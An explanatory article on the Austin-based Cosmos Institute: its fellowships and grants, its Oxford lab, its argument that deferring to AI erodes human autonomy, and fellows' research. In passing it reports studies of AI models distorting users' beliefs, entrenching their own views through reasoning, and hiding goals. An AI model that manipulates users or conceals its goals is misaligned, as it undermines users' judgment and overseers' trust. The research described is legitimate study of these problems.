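# The Cosmos Institute and its fellowships for philosophically trained AI builders

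## What is the Cosmos Institute, and how do its fellowships work?

The Cosmos Institute is a nonprofit based in Austin, Texas, that pays technologists and philosophers to build and study artificial intelligence. It wants AI that leaves people better able to think and decide for themselves. Its main programmes are a fellowship of up to a year and small, fast grants for prototypes. It also runs seminars and helped fund the creation of the Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab) at the University of Oxford.

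Brendan McCord, an American entrepreneur, founded the institute and chairs it. According to *Brendan McCord*, a short profile by the Mercatus Center, on whose board he sits, he spent 610 days underwater as a submarine officer, led the founding of the Defense Department's first applied AI organisation, and ran two AI start-ups that were acquired for $400 million. In *From Philosophy to Code*, a podcast interview at Oxford (McCord and Green, 2025), he said he had taken up philosophy about four years earlier, after selling both companies and having a second child. He had tried to write down his beliefs and found that he could not give a coherent account of them.

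The Cosmos Institute went public in September 2024; Wiggers (2024) reported the launch on the 4th in *The Cosmos Institute, whose founding fellows include Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark*. In its launch post, the institute announced the Oxford lab, the Cosmos Fellowship, a grants programme then called Cosmos Ventures, and a set of seminars and debates. Four people already held fellowships by that date. The institute also used the post to distance itself both from people who would pause AI for fear of extinction and from people who would speed it up for its own sake. It gave the title of Founding Fellow to some early associates, among them the economist Tyler Cowen and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The title recognises their association with the institute and is separate from the paid fellowships.

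### Philosopher-builders and philosophy-to-code

The Cosmos Institute wants to fund people it calls philosopher-builders. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a philosopher-builder as a technologist who treats the question "what should I build for?" as a first duty and then turns the answer into products and institutions. Such a person doesn't let metrics or the market decide the purpose. One of the institute's examples is the recommender system, the software that picks the next video or post. A conventional recommender learns what holds a user's attention, while a philosopher-builder would try to fit it to the person the user wants to become. To do that, the builder first needs a view about why that matters more than clicks.

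The model is Benjamin Franklin. Answering readers' questions on the Cosmos Institute blog in 2026, McCord explained that Franklin believed church, state and a narrow elite should not control access to knowledge, and founded a subscription library to put that belief into practice. McCord also told Green that he expects founders who begin with a bold philosophical vision to take over from garage hackers who ship something and iterate. His example was Ethereum, a blockchain platform that began with a white paper. One example is weak evidence of a trend, but the forecast helps explain why a philosophy institute recruits so heavily among company founders.

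The work is called philosophy-to-code. The launch post compares it to the American founders turning abstract principles into a legal framework. Cosmos wants to do the same with software, so that ideas such as autonomy shape how AI systems behave. A fairly literal example is PyETR, an open-source Python package from Oxford's HAI Lab that models the lab director's theory of human reasoning. The theory holds that reasoning aims at judgments that stay stable under further questioning, and the package turns that into operations a computer can run.

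The lab also cites two precedents. Bertrand Russell's work on mathematical knowledge eventually led to Alan Turing's definition of a universal computer, and Michael Bratman's philosophy of practical reason influenced the design of software agents. These examples are good evidence that philosophy can end up in working machines, but weaker evidence that an institution can make this happen on purpose, as Cosmos is trying to do. Nobody steered Russell's logic towards Turing's machine, and the process took far longer than a fellowship lasts.

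Three commitments, which Cosmos calls pillars, say what the code should serve:

- Truth-seeking, which the institute called "reason" at its launch, is the ability to inquire openly and correct one's errors. Cosmos takes it from John Stuart Mill.
- Decentralization means systems that resist coercion, capture and control. The source is Alexis de Tocqueville's account of free associations in America.
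- Autonomy is the cultivated capacity for self-direction, with Aristotle as the main ancestor.

The institute has slightly changed how it describes itself since 2024. Its launch post was mostly about training technologists and entrepreneurs. By November 2026, its blog's home page, *AI is remaking the institutions of a free society*, put institutions first and described backing the founders and researchers who build them.

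### The kinds of support and their terms

Cosmos uses "fellow" to mean several different things, with very different amounts of money attached. The table lists the institute's published terms, with those for Senior Research Fellows dating from March 2025.

| | Who may apply | How Cosmos chooses | Money | Length | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Fellowship | Experienced researchers and promising junior people, when a round is open | Looks for potential in both AI and philosophy; no published procedure | $75,000 a year pro rata, plus travel; extra compute available | Up to one year, extension possible | None listed |
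| Senior Research Fellow | Nobody; invitation only | Confidential nominations go to an anonymous committee | Varies with seniority and the scope of the work; quarterly or other agreed instalments | 2 to 7 years | One event a year and a pledge of honour; no required outputs |
| Cosmos Grants (autonomy and truth-seeking) | Anyone, alone or in a team; no credentials needed | Looks for talent and an idea that can become a prototype; decision in about four weeks | Usually $1,000 to $10,000, more for exceptional proposals | 90 days | A working prototype or other major deliverable |
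| Cosmos Grants (scholarship) | Faculty, graduate students and academic researchers, mainly in the humanities and social sciences | No published procedure | Cost of AI tools and credits, typically under $5,000 | Not stated | None listed |

The Cosmos Fellowship is the only one of the institute's fellowships that can pay enough to live on. It was closed to applications in August 2026, when the Cosmos Institute's *Research & Fellowships* page had only a form for expressions of interest, and in November the blog's home page still had an invitation to register interest. The first public round ran until 1 December 2024. Cosmos then described the fellowship as a full-time position lasting between a term and a year, at the HAI Lab or a partner institution that agreed to host the fellow, with either relocation or hybrid work. Fellows could work with a mentor or pursue their own project.

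The $75,000 is pro rata, and a fellow may stay for only one term. An Oxford term has eight weeks of teaching, which comes to about $11,500 (8/52 of $75,000). Someone who gives up a job at an AI company for a term would therefore get roughly the amount of one large Cosmos grant, plus travel.

A year-long fellowship costs the institute as much as seven and a half grants of $10,000, before travel and compute. Ninety days at the fellowship rate comes to about $18,500, so even a $10,000 grant covers only a little over half of what a fellow earns in that time, and a $1,000 grant about a twentieth. Most grantees must be building their prototypes alongside a job or a degree, or living on other money.

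Senior Research Fellows have much looser terms, at least on paper. In March 2025, the Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Senior Research Fellowship* page described an award made to a person rather than an employer, with no evaluation while it runs. The fellow holds one event a year to share the work with the Cosmos community, and pledges to pursue the plan as well as possible and to suspend the fellowship or resign if necessary. The selection committee is drawn from the Cosmos community and looks for creativity, a concrete vision, and reason to think the award would help the fellow realise it. Cosmos argues that the search for new ideas needs freedom from financial pressure, which long awards with no deliverables provide. But outsiders have little to check, because there are no deliverables and the nominators and judges are secret.

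Two people held the title under those terms in 2025. In June 2026, the institute named eight more in *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group*. It is not publicly known whether the 2025 terms apply to them. The announcement describes what they will study but not their pay, length of appointment or duties. There is some reason to doubt that the terms apply, since five of the eight hold jobs at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, the other three are professors, and the institute's research page lists them under "Research Team and Collaborators" without mentioning an award. They might be receiving multi-year grants or be unpaid affiliates with a title, so it would be a mistake to assume that all ten people are on long stipends.

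Cosmos has also named its first "Incubation Fellow", Samuele Marro. The Cosmos Institute's newsletter *New Decentralized AI Project and Philosophy x Entrepreneurship Series (Sept 2025)* (2025) reports that Marro has launched an Institute for Decentralized AI with five funded places for visitors at Oxford and Stanford. It doesn't give the terms of the Incubation Fellow position.

Cosmos Grants are the institute's most open programme. They are modelled on Emergent Ventures, Tyler Cowen's grant programme, which makes quick decisions with little paperwork. According to *Cosmos Grants are back!*, the Cosmos Institute's call for the 2026 round, the money is for projects that move too fast or are too early for research funders, and that may not suit an AI company's commercial priorities. The technologists Alex Komoroske, Zoe Weinberg and Darren Zhu lead the programme. Both new and existing projects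 qualify, and most applicants are individuals.

The latest round of grants closed on 26 July 2026, and the Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants* page has since accepted only expressions of interest. The page lists three tracks. One is for tools that reduce people's deference to AI or help them form their own judgment. Another is for truth-seeking, in partnership with the free-speech group FIRE. In the third, Cosmos and the Institute for Humane Studies (IHS) instead pay for the AI tools that academics use in their own research.

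McCord told Green in 2025 that the programme had backed 100 projects in the previous year, and by November 2026 the institute put its total at more than 150. If 150 projects had each received $10,000, the total would be $1.5 million, enough to fund twenty fellowship years. The real figure is probably lower, since many awards fall below the usual ceiling. Because the grants are small, a long list of funded projects does not necessarily mean large spending.

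### What the Oxford connection consists of

The connection to Oxford has four parts: a laboratory, a professorship, a seminar and a lecture.

The HAI Lab is part of the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which sits within the Faculty of Philosophy. The university's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab* describes the lab as a research initiative that Cosmos supports, and the philosophy news site Daily Nous reported in *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* that Cosmos funds it. Neither gave a sum. In September 2025 the lab moved into the university's new Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities. The ethics institute has also adopted some of Cosmos's vocabulary. It now treats philosophy-to-code as one of its research areas, and its *Philosophy to code* page uses the term "philosopher-builder".

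Philipp Koralus, a philosopher who works on human reasoning, directs the lab and is the first McCord Professor of Philosophy and AI. In the university's announcement, McCord referred to "the endowment" of the chair. An endowment pays for a post with income from capital, so the professorship should not depend on a new gift each year. Koralus has also been a Cosmos Senior Research Fellow since 2025, so he has a personal award from the institute as well as a lab it funds and a chair named after its founder. None of this is improper or hidden, but Koralus and McCord are not independent when they praise each other's projects.

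The staff overlap too. Of the fifteen people on the lab's page, eight are labelled "Cosmos Fellow", usually beside an Oxford title such as research associate. The lab gives fellows placed there colleagues and a university affiliation, but the fellowship is an award from Cosmos, not an Oxford degree or college fellowship. Some of the eight are separately enrolled as Oxford doctoral students.

Koralus and McCord teach the seminar together each year in Trinity Term, which runs from April to June. McCord told Green that the participants were graduate students, about half from computer science and half from philosophy. The seminar pairs texts with practitioners. For example, the group might read Mill on how societies correct their errors, and then hear from the head of collective intelligence at Midjourney, a company that makes image-generating AI. The first meeting in 2025 covered truth-seeking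 AI, and the readings were chapter two of Mill's *On Liberty*, extracts from Plato's *Theaetetus* and a paper by Koralus. According to the programme from HAI Lab (2025), the term ended with a clinic on writing grant applications, and Cosmos had set aside money for the participants' summer projects.

The annual Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture is the smallest of the four. Leslie Valiant, a Harvard computer scientist and Turing Award winner, gave the first, on "educability". The Institute for Ethics in AI's *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture* page lists Jack Clark as the speaker for 20 May 2026, followed by a conversation with McCord. Clark is a prominent speaker, but he is also one of the institute's Founding Fellows.

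### Austin and the partnership with FIRE

The institute's connection to Austin is weaker. The nonprofit's Every.org donation page, *Cosmos Institute*, gives its location as Austin, and McCord lives there with his family. The Cosmos Institute's *Seminars & Events* page lists four gatherings in Austin between October 2025 and March 2026, on science, free speech and education, along with what Cosmos called its inaugural symposium. Other events took place in London, Aspen, Annapolis and Healdsburg, California. The HAI Lab is the only host Cosmos names when describing where its fellows may work. Harvey Lederman, one of the 2026 Senior Research Fellows, is a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, but his appointment did not come with a university partnership.

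The most substantial of the Austin events came from the partnership with FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American group that campaigns for free speech. In May 2025 FIRE (2025) and Cosmos announced a $1 million grant programme for open-source AI that helps people find the truth. The $1 million includes computing credits from Prime Intellect, a company that runs a platform for decentralized AI development, and the partners did not say how much was cash. The individual grants had the usual Cosmos terms of $1,000 to $10,000 and ninety days. Suggested projects included a program that challenges the user's assumptions and a public arena where AI models debate in front of a crowd that votes.

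The partnership between FIRE and Cosmos consists of a shared grant pool and a joint symposium in Austin, which was set for 5 and 6 December 2025 with Jonathan Rauch, author of *The Constitution of Knowledge*, as moderator. The two organizations promised that the best projects funded by 1 November could compete for a place at the symposium. FIRE was still a partner in the truth-seeking track for the 2026 round.

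### Donors and the investment arm

Little is public about who funds Cosmos, which is a public charity under US tax law. Its FAQ attributes most of its income to individuals and foundations that share its commitment to "the principles of a free society", but does not name them. It also lists donations from Every, apparently the giving platform that hosts its donation page, and paid newsletter subscriptions. McCord is one known donor. When Green remarked in their interview that McCord had put his own money into the work, McCord did not dispute it, though neither mentioned an amount. McCord then complained that philanthropists give generously to work on AI as a threat to human survival and far too little to work on human flourishing.

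Cosmos Holdings is a company that operates alongside the charity. In his note *Introducing Cosmos*, founding member Johnathan Bi writes that the institute handles education, fellowships and grants, while the for-profit company incubates its own start-ups and invests in founders whose companies fit the mission. He gives no figures for the company's size and names no investments. The two sides look for much the same people, so a grantee whose prototype turns into a company is an obvious prospect for investment. Bi's note sets out no rule for keeping a charitable award separate from a later commercial stake.

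## What does Cosmos mean by autonomy, and does AI threaten it?

Cosmos worries mainly about AI's effect on autonomy. *Transcript for Interview with Brendan McCord on Autonomy and AI* (Bi, 2025) opens with a friend who asks ChatGPT where to eat and what to text women on dating apps. The friend is clever, and ChatGPT's suggestions are better than the restaurants he finds himself. Bi introduces McCord as holding that this kind of offloading is the real danger of AI.

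In *Tool or Tyrant*, a talk at the site of Aristotle's school in Athens, McCord defined autonomy as freedom in both mind and action. Freedom of action is liberty in the ordinary sense, the absence of coercion. Freedom of mind is closer to self-mastery, meaning that you have developed the ability to deliberate and can act on what you conclude. A thoughtful prisoner has self-mastery without liberty, while a teenager who does whatever a chatbot suggests has liberty but little self-mastery.

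McCord's favourite illustration is the "Claude Boys", schoolboys in a joke posted on X in late 2024 who let Anthropic's assistant Claude run their lives. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, which McCord wrote in August 2025, hundreds of people then took up the role online. He treats this as an early warning, but it is weak evidence because people acting out a joke may not live that way.

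### The argument and where it comes from

McCord spreads his argument over several talks and essays. Put in order, it has four steps:

1. A good life requires a person to direct it. Nobody can hand you love, creative work or wisdom, because they consist partly in your own striving.
2. Self-direction is a capacity that grows with use and weakens without it.
3. AI invites people to hand over deliberation as well as labour. It can suggest what to want, as well as how to get it.
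4. So widespread use of AI can weaken self-direction, even when the advice is good.

Unlike most complaints about AI advice, which are about its errors, McCord's argument gets stronger as the errors disappear, because people have little reason to check good advice. A therapist commenting on one of his essays for the Cosmos Institute wrote that "the damage isn't in the bad outputs" but in the good ones.

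The account of the good life comes from Aristotle. McCord reads him as saying that tools can provide food, shelter and safety, but that happiness consists of activities people have to perform themselves. The idea of a capacity built by practice also comes from Aristotle, who held that we become just by doing just acts. McCord thinks Aristotle undervalued markets, and rejects his view that law should enforce a hierarchy of purposes.

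The Cosmos Institute takes the idea of *Bildung* from Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian diplomat who designed the University of Berlin. Its *You Are Not a Function* explains *Bildung* as the free development of a person's powers into a whole, through encounters with things that resist them. In *The Limits of State Action*, Humboldt argued that what people do only under guidance stays foreign to them, however well they do it.

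John Stuart Mill adopted this idea in *On Liberty* (1859) and came close to McCord's conclusion. He wrote that people exercise judgment only when they make choices. He granted that someone might be guided down a good path without ever choosing, but asked what such a person would be worth as a human being.

The political version of the argument draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, who feared a mild government that would look after its citizens so thoroughly that it spared them the trouble of thinking. McCord fears that AI could automate this "soft despotism". Tocqueville's remedy was for citizens to practice self-government, which, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, he believed turns weak individuals into strong ones. But Tocqueville only partly supports the case against relying on AI. The political scientist Ballingall notes that he also thought freedom would destroy itself unless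 people were inclined to look outside themselves for counsel. He would have objected to some ways of taking advice, but hardly to taking advice in general.

### Is AI different from writing?

People have long handed mental work to tools. In *Outsourcing Without Fear?*, the philosopher Levy notes that the calculator has probably made us much worse at mental arithmetic. Few people seem to mind that loss, so Cosmos needs to explain why AI should worry us more.

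Cosmos argues that earlier tools took over narrower tasks than AI does. In the institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?*, Harry Law says that writing took over recall, the abacus took over calculation, and the map and compass took over part of our sense of direction. Printing similarly took over copying but left readers to decide what to believe. McCord told Green that he doesn't much mind being a bad navigator, but that losing the ability to deliberate about his ends would threaten his chance of living well.

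The contrast is too sharp. In his Athens talk, McCord himself cited Plato's warning that writing would weaken memory and produce superficial understanding. Books such as catechisms and self-help manuals have also long given readers finished judgments about how to live. A chatbot differs from these books only in degree, though the difference is large, because it answers questions about your own case immediately and at any hour.

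Law's own answer to the question in his title is no. He sorts technologies by how much judgment they leave to the user, and says that most do several of these things at once. Suppose a nurse of thirty is wondering whether to retrain as a teacher, and consults an AI adviser. His four categories would apply roughly like this:

| What the technology does | What the adviser does for the nurse | Verdict on Cosmos's argument |
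|---|---|---|
| Augments her | Finds out what teachers earn, what training costs and why people leave the job | Welcome |
| Configures her choices | Shows her five careers out of hundreds, in an order it has picked | Depends on whose interests the order serves |
| Simulates her judgment | Weighs everything up and recommends teaching | Risky, since she now picks among ready-made answers |
| Replaces her | Enrols her on a course and resigns her post | Condemned, unless she had already decided and delegated only the paperwork |

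The Cosmos Institute's *AI vs. the Self-Directed Career*, based on a talk McCord gave at MIT, explains that careers matter so much to him because he thinks, following Humboldt, that people discover what they are capable of largely through their work. He recommends some deliberate friction, such as a physician sometimes working through a diagnosis without AI. A good adviser might ask the nurse which parts of her job she would miss, argue against her favourite option, and suggest a week in a classroom before she decides.

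The question "Which should I choose?" is harmless from someone who has thought about the choice for months and wants a second opinion. McCord fears the case where someone asks it about everything. His argument is against that habit, which a developer can't easily detect from one conversation.

### Adam Smith's spectator

McCord extends the argument to morality in his lecture on Adam Smith, which the Cosmos Institute published in October 2025 as *The Artificial Spectator*. Smith thought we judge our own conduct by imagining how an impartial observer would see it. We learn to do this from other people's reactions, and with practice it becomes a habit. McCord stresses that the observer has to be internal. Someone who asks ChatGPT what to do gets a verdict but doesn't train their conscience through the effort of imagining another point of view.

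McCord often turns to AI when his four-year-old asks why the ocean is salty, because its explanation is better than his. But when the child asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two, McCord thinks he should answer the question himself, however badly, because they both learn something from his fumbling.

Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, had already proposed the opposite, that an external tool could play the spectator's role with more knowledge and impartiality than the spectator in our heads. The two views still overlap. Tomczak wants the tool to augment a person's own thinking, and McCord accepts that we develop judgment by engaging with other perspectives. AI could provide one of those perspectives, but Tomczak and McCord would disagree about a user who consulted it and went no further.

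McCord's argument is weaker where the decision mainly affects someone else. He says that a judge who leaves sentencing to an algorithm gives up the struggle that builds judicial wisdom. But a sentence mainly affects the defendant, so if the algorithm gave fairer sentences, the judge's loss of practice would be a poor reason to refuse it. Better reasons include the defendant's right to an explanation and the difficulty of auditing the algorithm, but these don't depend on the judge's character.

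### Koralus's alternative to nudging

Philipp Koralus, who directs the HAI Lab, starts from the opposite worry, that people will increasingly need AI just to cope. In his paper on AI agents, Koralus (2025) argues that modern life has given people more opportunities but also more questions to settle before they can use them. This creates a dilemma, because people may be too overwhelmed to act without AI's help, but accepting it may put them under the control of whoever frames their choices. That control would be a large-scale version of "nudging", which means arranging options so that people tend to pick what is supposed to be good for them.

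His solution is AI that works like a Socratic partner, an idea that draws on his "erotetic" theory of reasoning, from the Greek for questioning. The theory holds that we treat information as raising questions, that we make mistakes when we accept an answer too early, and that a sound conclusion is one that would survive further questions. Suppose you hear that either Ana will join a law firm and move to Boston, or she will stay in teaching and live near her family. Then you hear that she is moving to Boston. It doesn't follow that she is joining the law firm, because her family might live in Boston and she might be going there to teach. If you concluded that she was joining the firm, you took the second fact as settling which alternative was true and stopped asking questions.

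On his podcast with Green, McCord described the design that follows from this, which Koralus calls the "inquiry complex." The idea is that any serious question opens up related ones, and AI can help people find them and raise counterarguments. McCord pictured nudging as paths that converge on an outcome someone else chose, and the inquiry complex as paths that spread out.

This answers the complaint that Cosmos wants people to struggle alone, but it doesn't remove the problem of influence. A system that picks the questions can steer someone almost as well as one that picks the answers, and many readers of Plato have suspected Socrates of steering people this way. Koralus wants truth-seeking to be decentralized partly so that no single source of questions dominates.

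### The case for deferring to AI

Cosmos has published the opposing case itself. In the Claude Boys essay, McCord sets out four arguments for letting AI decide:

- People neglect scale. One identifiable victim moves them more than thousands of statistical ones, and they discount the future.
- They are morally confused, since their intuitions evolved for small groups.
- They fail to coordinate on problems such as pandemics and climate change.
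- They act against their own preferences, for example by eating and drinking too much.

If an AI did better on all four counts, refusing its guidance could look like negligence.

McCord's main reply is that these arguments treat a good life as a set of outcomes, when part of its value lies in making one's own choices. He accepts that some people will choose badly and that some of those choices will end in tragedy. He adds that certain goods, such as family love, can't be measured on a common scale, and that obligations to friends and relatives lose their point if a system fulfills them for us.

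A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would say that this assumes what it needs to prove. McCord has two replies that a consequentialist should take more seriously, because they don't depend on valuing autonomy for its own sake. First, an AI that shapes people's preferences could make them satisfied with almost anything, so their satisfaction would no longer show that the advice was good. Second, if millions of people follow the same decision rule, they all make the same mistakes, and society loses the variety of experiments it learns from.

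He also argues that people who admit they have almost no idea what the best future looks like can't be confident that maximizing expected value is the right rule. This argument is fair, but it applies equally to confidence that self-direction is the highest good.

It is less clear who holds the view he is attacking. He attributes it to "serious thinkers" and, in the podcast, especially to effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The only contemporary he quotes in the essay is the philosopher William MacAskill, whose remark about how little we know about the best futures doesn't recommend handing over our choices.

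### Is autonomy enough, and can Cosmos be neutral about it?

The philosopher B. Scot Rousse published "The Limits of Autonomy" in his newsletter, *Without Why*, two weeks after Bi's interview with McCord came out. He shares the concern about deference to AI but argues that individual autonomy is only part of what is at stake, and that care gives autonomy its substance and direction. He had made a related case that June in a talk, *Who cares about values?* (Rousse, 2025), where he traced the history of the phrase "human values" and concluded that both values and autonomy are inadequate abstractions for the challenges people face.

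The nurse could reason flawlessly about pay, hours and training and still be unable to choose between the jobs if nothing about either mattered to her. She may decide to stay because she can't bear to leave her patients. Deliberation didn't make her care about them, and more practice at it wouldn't have. Rousse (2025), in *Care at the Edge of Automation*, adds that technologies shape the people who use them, so an AI adviser might change what she cares about as well as how she reasons.

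McCord partly answered this when he told Green that he regards self-direction as what makes many other goods meaningful, not as the only thing that makes us human. Cosmos has also moved towards Rousse's subject in *AI and American Nihilism*, which describes a decline in people's ability to experience some things as mattering more than others, and says that this erodes autonomy. Cosmos can therefore treat care as something that autonomy needs, whereas Rousse would put care first. The difference matters for design, because a tool that makes someone better at questioning may leave her no clearer about what she cares about.

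Cosmos calls itself liberal, but liberals often hold that institutions should stay neutral between ways of living, and Cosmos plainly prefers one. A commenter on a Cosmos essay found it ironic to tell others how they ought to live in the name of autonomy. The New Atlantis' *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* likewise argues that no account of technology's benefits and harms can be neutral.

Cosmos could reply that autonomy concerns how people come to hold a way of life, not which one they hold. A nun who has thought hard about her vows may be as autonomous as an entrepreneur. *You Are Not a Function* says that formation can't be specified in advance, because defining the finished person would turn formation into training. But this view isn't fully neutral, since it ranks the reflective nun above one who obeys because her community always has. Cosmos's launch post also names self-mastery, rational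 deliberation and courage as traits to protect.

A private charity doesn't need to be neutral in the way a state might. It can promote an ideal as a church does, provided people are free to ignore it. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that self-mastery becomes dangerous when someone claims to know a person's "real" self and forces them to live up to it. McCord guards against this by defending the freedom to choose badly, and to be consistent, he must extend that freedom to people who choose to defer. Philosophy-to-code is a harder case, because if Cosmos built its ideal into AI systems that billions use, people who simply wanted an answer would need a way to switch off the systems' questions.

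### What the evidence supports

Cosmos often says that AI already mediates 20% of waking life. Law explains the calculation in his essay. People spend about five hours a day on social media, streaming video and music, and he assumes that algorithms steer two-thirds of that, or about 3.3 of roughly 16 waking hours. The figure therefore mostly reflects recommender systems choosing the next video, and is weak evidence of how often people ask a chatbot how to live.

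Experiments give better support for the claim that unused skills weaken or never develop. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam, when they no longer had the chatbot. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints. Their practice scores were 127% higher, and the harm on the exam largely disappeared. These results fit Cosmos's argument well, including its claim that design matters.

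Adults learning a skill show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar coding library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without one. Participants who used the assistant to understand the code tended to do better than those who just had it write the code.

The best-known study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), is weaker. Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and most had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which the groups swapped conditions. The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025)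 cites the study when it describes a "slow hollowing-out" of human faculties, but a sample this small can't support nearly so strong a claim. People may also remember little of an essay they didn't write without any lasting harm to their thinking.

These studies cover maths, coding and essays. McCord's argument is about deciding how to live, and it isn't obvious that practice works the same way there. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) distinguish a person's general autonomy from autonomy within a particular area of skill. A programmer who forgets some syntax loses a little autonomy in programming, but may gain time to think about her life. To support McCord's conclusion, the studies would need to show that deferring in one area makes people worse at judging in others, which none of them tested.

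The closest evidence is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Users also tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others. That supports McCord's point that people may not notice or mind what they are giving up, although the low rate of severe cases suggests that Claude Boys are rare. The study couldn't show whether anyone's judgment got worse over time.

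McCord expects the main effect to come later. He thinks the adults who use AI well today are relying on judgment they formed before it was everywhere, and that children won't have that to draw on. Researchers can't test this yet, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and a child who was six then is only about ten now.

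## Who are the fellows, and what have they produced?

Cosmos named its first four fellows at its launch in September 2024: Carina Peng, Ryan Othniel Kearns, Whitney Deng and Vincent Wang-Maścianica. Wang-Maścianica later became a Senior Research Fellow and works at the HAI Lab in Oxford. Kearns was still a Cosmos Fellow a year after the launch, when an institute newsletter advertised his talk on AI agents at an Oxford summit. The institute's fellowship page doesn't describe what any of the four made.

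On the same page, the Cosmos Institute credits the 2025 cohort with "NeurIPS papers, open-source software, and industry-supported research" (NeurIPS is one of the main machine-learning conferences), but doesn't name its members. Some members are probably among the people the HAI Lab labels "Cosmos Fellow".

Gavin Leech, who founded the research consultancy Arb, was a 2025 fellow. His CV lists the fellowship, a book on the history of large AI models, a 2026 ICML paper on AI evaluation, and a paper under review at NeurIPS. He doesn't say which of these Cosmos supported. The book came out of his job at the Dwarkesh Podcast, so it shouldn't count as a result of the fellowship. Samuele Marro, an Oxford researcher, became the institute's first Incubation Fellow in 2025.

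The two fellows known from 2026 both started with small Cosmos grants. Tianyi Alex Qiu is an AI alignment researcher who has worked at Anthropic and at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The other, whom the Cosmos Institute identifies only as Steven, built a tool called Priori. He is probably Steven Molotnikov, an MIT-affiliated researcher and former fusion engineer. Molotnikov won a grant in August 2025 to expose hidden goals in AI systems, and Cosmos later mentioned that someone from that group of grantees had built an interface for finer control over AI, a description that fits Priori.

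### The Senior Research Fellows of June 2026

The eight people whom the Cosmos Institute added to its research group in June 2026 are much more senior.

| Employer | Fellow | Main interest |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Séb Krier | Policy for the most advanced AI systems |
| Google DeepMind | Julia Haas | How minds value things, and whether AI could be moral |
| OpenAI | Houda Nait El Barj | AI that adapts to people over time |
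| Anthropic | Matthew Botvinick | AI and the rule of law |
| Microsoft | Ben Bariach | AI safety and preparing for superintelligence |
| Johns Hopkins and the Australian National University | Seth Lazar | Moral and political philosophy of AI |
| University of Texas at Austin | Harvey Lederman | Decision theory, philosophy of AI and Chinese neo-Confucianism |
| Stanford | Andrew Hall | Whether AI systems can be trusted with power |

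Their biographies describe work they did before Cosmos appointed them. Hall's lab, for example, produced the Dictatorship Eval, a test of how language models respond to authoritarian requests, and Anthropic has cited it in evaluating its own models. Such work is good evidence that Cosmos can attract influential people, but not that Cosmos has changed what they do.

### Belief lock-in

Qiu studies how AI could lock beliefs in place, both its own and its users'. His work on AI reasoning starts from the rule of probability that a reasoner who uses evidence properly can't predict which way it will next change its mind, because if it could, it should have changed its mind already.

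Suppose a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and is about to receive a poll of legislators. The poll has an 80% chance of looking favourable if the bill is going to pass, and a 30% chance if it isn't. A favourable poll should raise the model's estimate to 86%, and an unfavourable one should lower it to 40%. Overall, the poll has a 65% chance of being favourable, so the expected later estimate is 0.65 × 86% + 0.35 × 40%, which is 70% again. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

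If a model starts at 70% on many questions and averages 80% after reasoning, its updates are predictable. If it also tends to drop to 20% on questions where it starts at 30%, its reasoning is entrenching its initial views by pushing it further towards them.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this idea into a test, with Qiu as joint first author. They fitted a straight line to a model's answers across many questions:

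change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

M is the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a proper reasoner, and a positive value indicates entrenchment. In the example above, the belief changes by −10 points when it starts at 30% and by +10 points when it starts at 70%, so M is 20/40, or 0.5.

The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o rated how strongly each model's reasoning leaned at each step. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting, 0.086 on paper reviews and 0.103 on the Reddit opinions. These figures are for a single step, so the bias can add up over a long chain of reasoning.

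Telling the models to think critically barely helped, lowering the average score across all the tests from 0.075 to 0.072. Debate between two copies of a model had mixed results. On forecasting, none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero, but on paper reviews 11 of 18 were significantly positive. Cosmos puts a lot of faith in open argument as a route to truth, and these results suggest that how well it works depends on the subject.

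In forecasting, models with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions, which suggests that the score measures a real fault. He and his colleagues didn't establish the same link for paper reviews. Relying on GPT-4o as the judge is also a problem, since a long argument may sound more confident than a short one even if the model's estimate hasn't changed. Two human raters mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but long arguments may sound more confident to them too. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

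A score of zero doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. A model that raised every estimate by ten points would score zero, and so would one that never changed its estimates. Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* (2025) lists the project that Cosmos funded as "Martingale Training". Qiu proposed using reinforcement learning to produce models that avoid lock-in. If he rewarded only a low score, he could end up with a model that ignores evidence, so the training would also have to reward accuracy.

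Others have already used the score. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies it to AI agents working on biochemical problems and uses an agent's earlier beliefs to deal with noise in the measurements.

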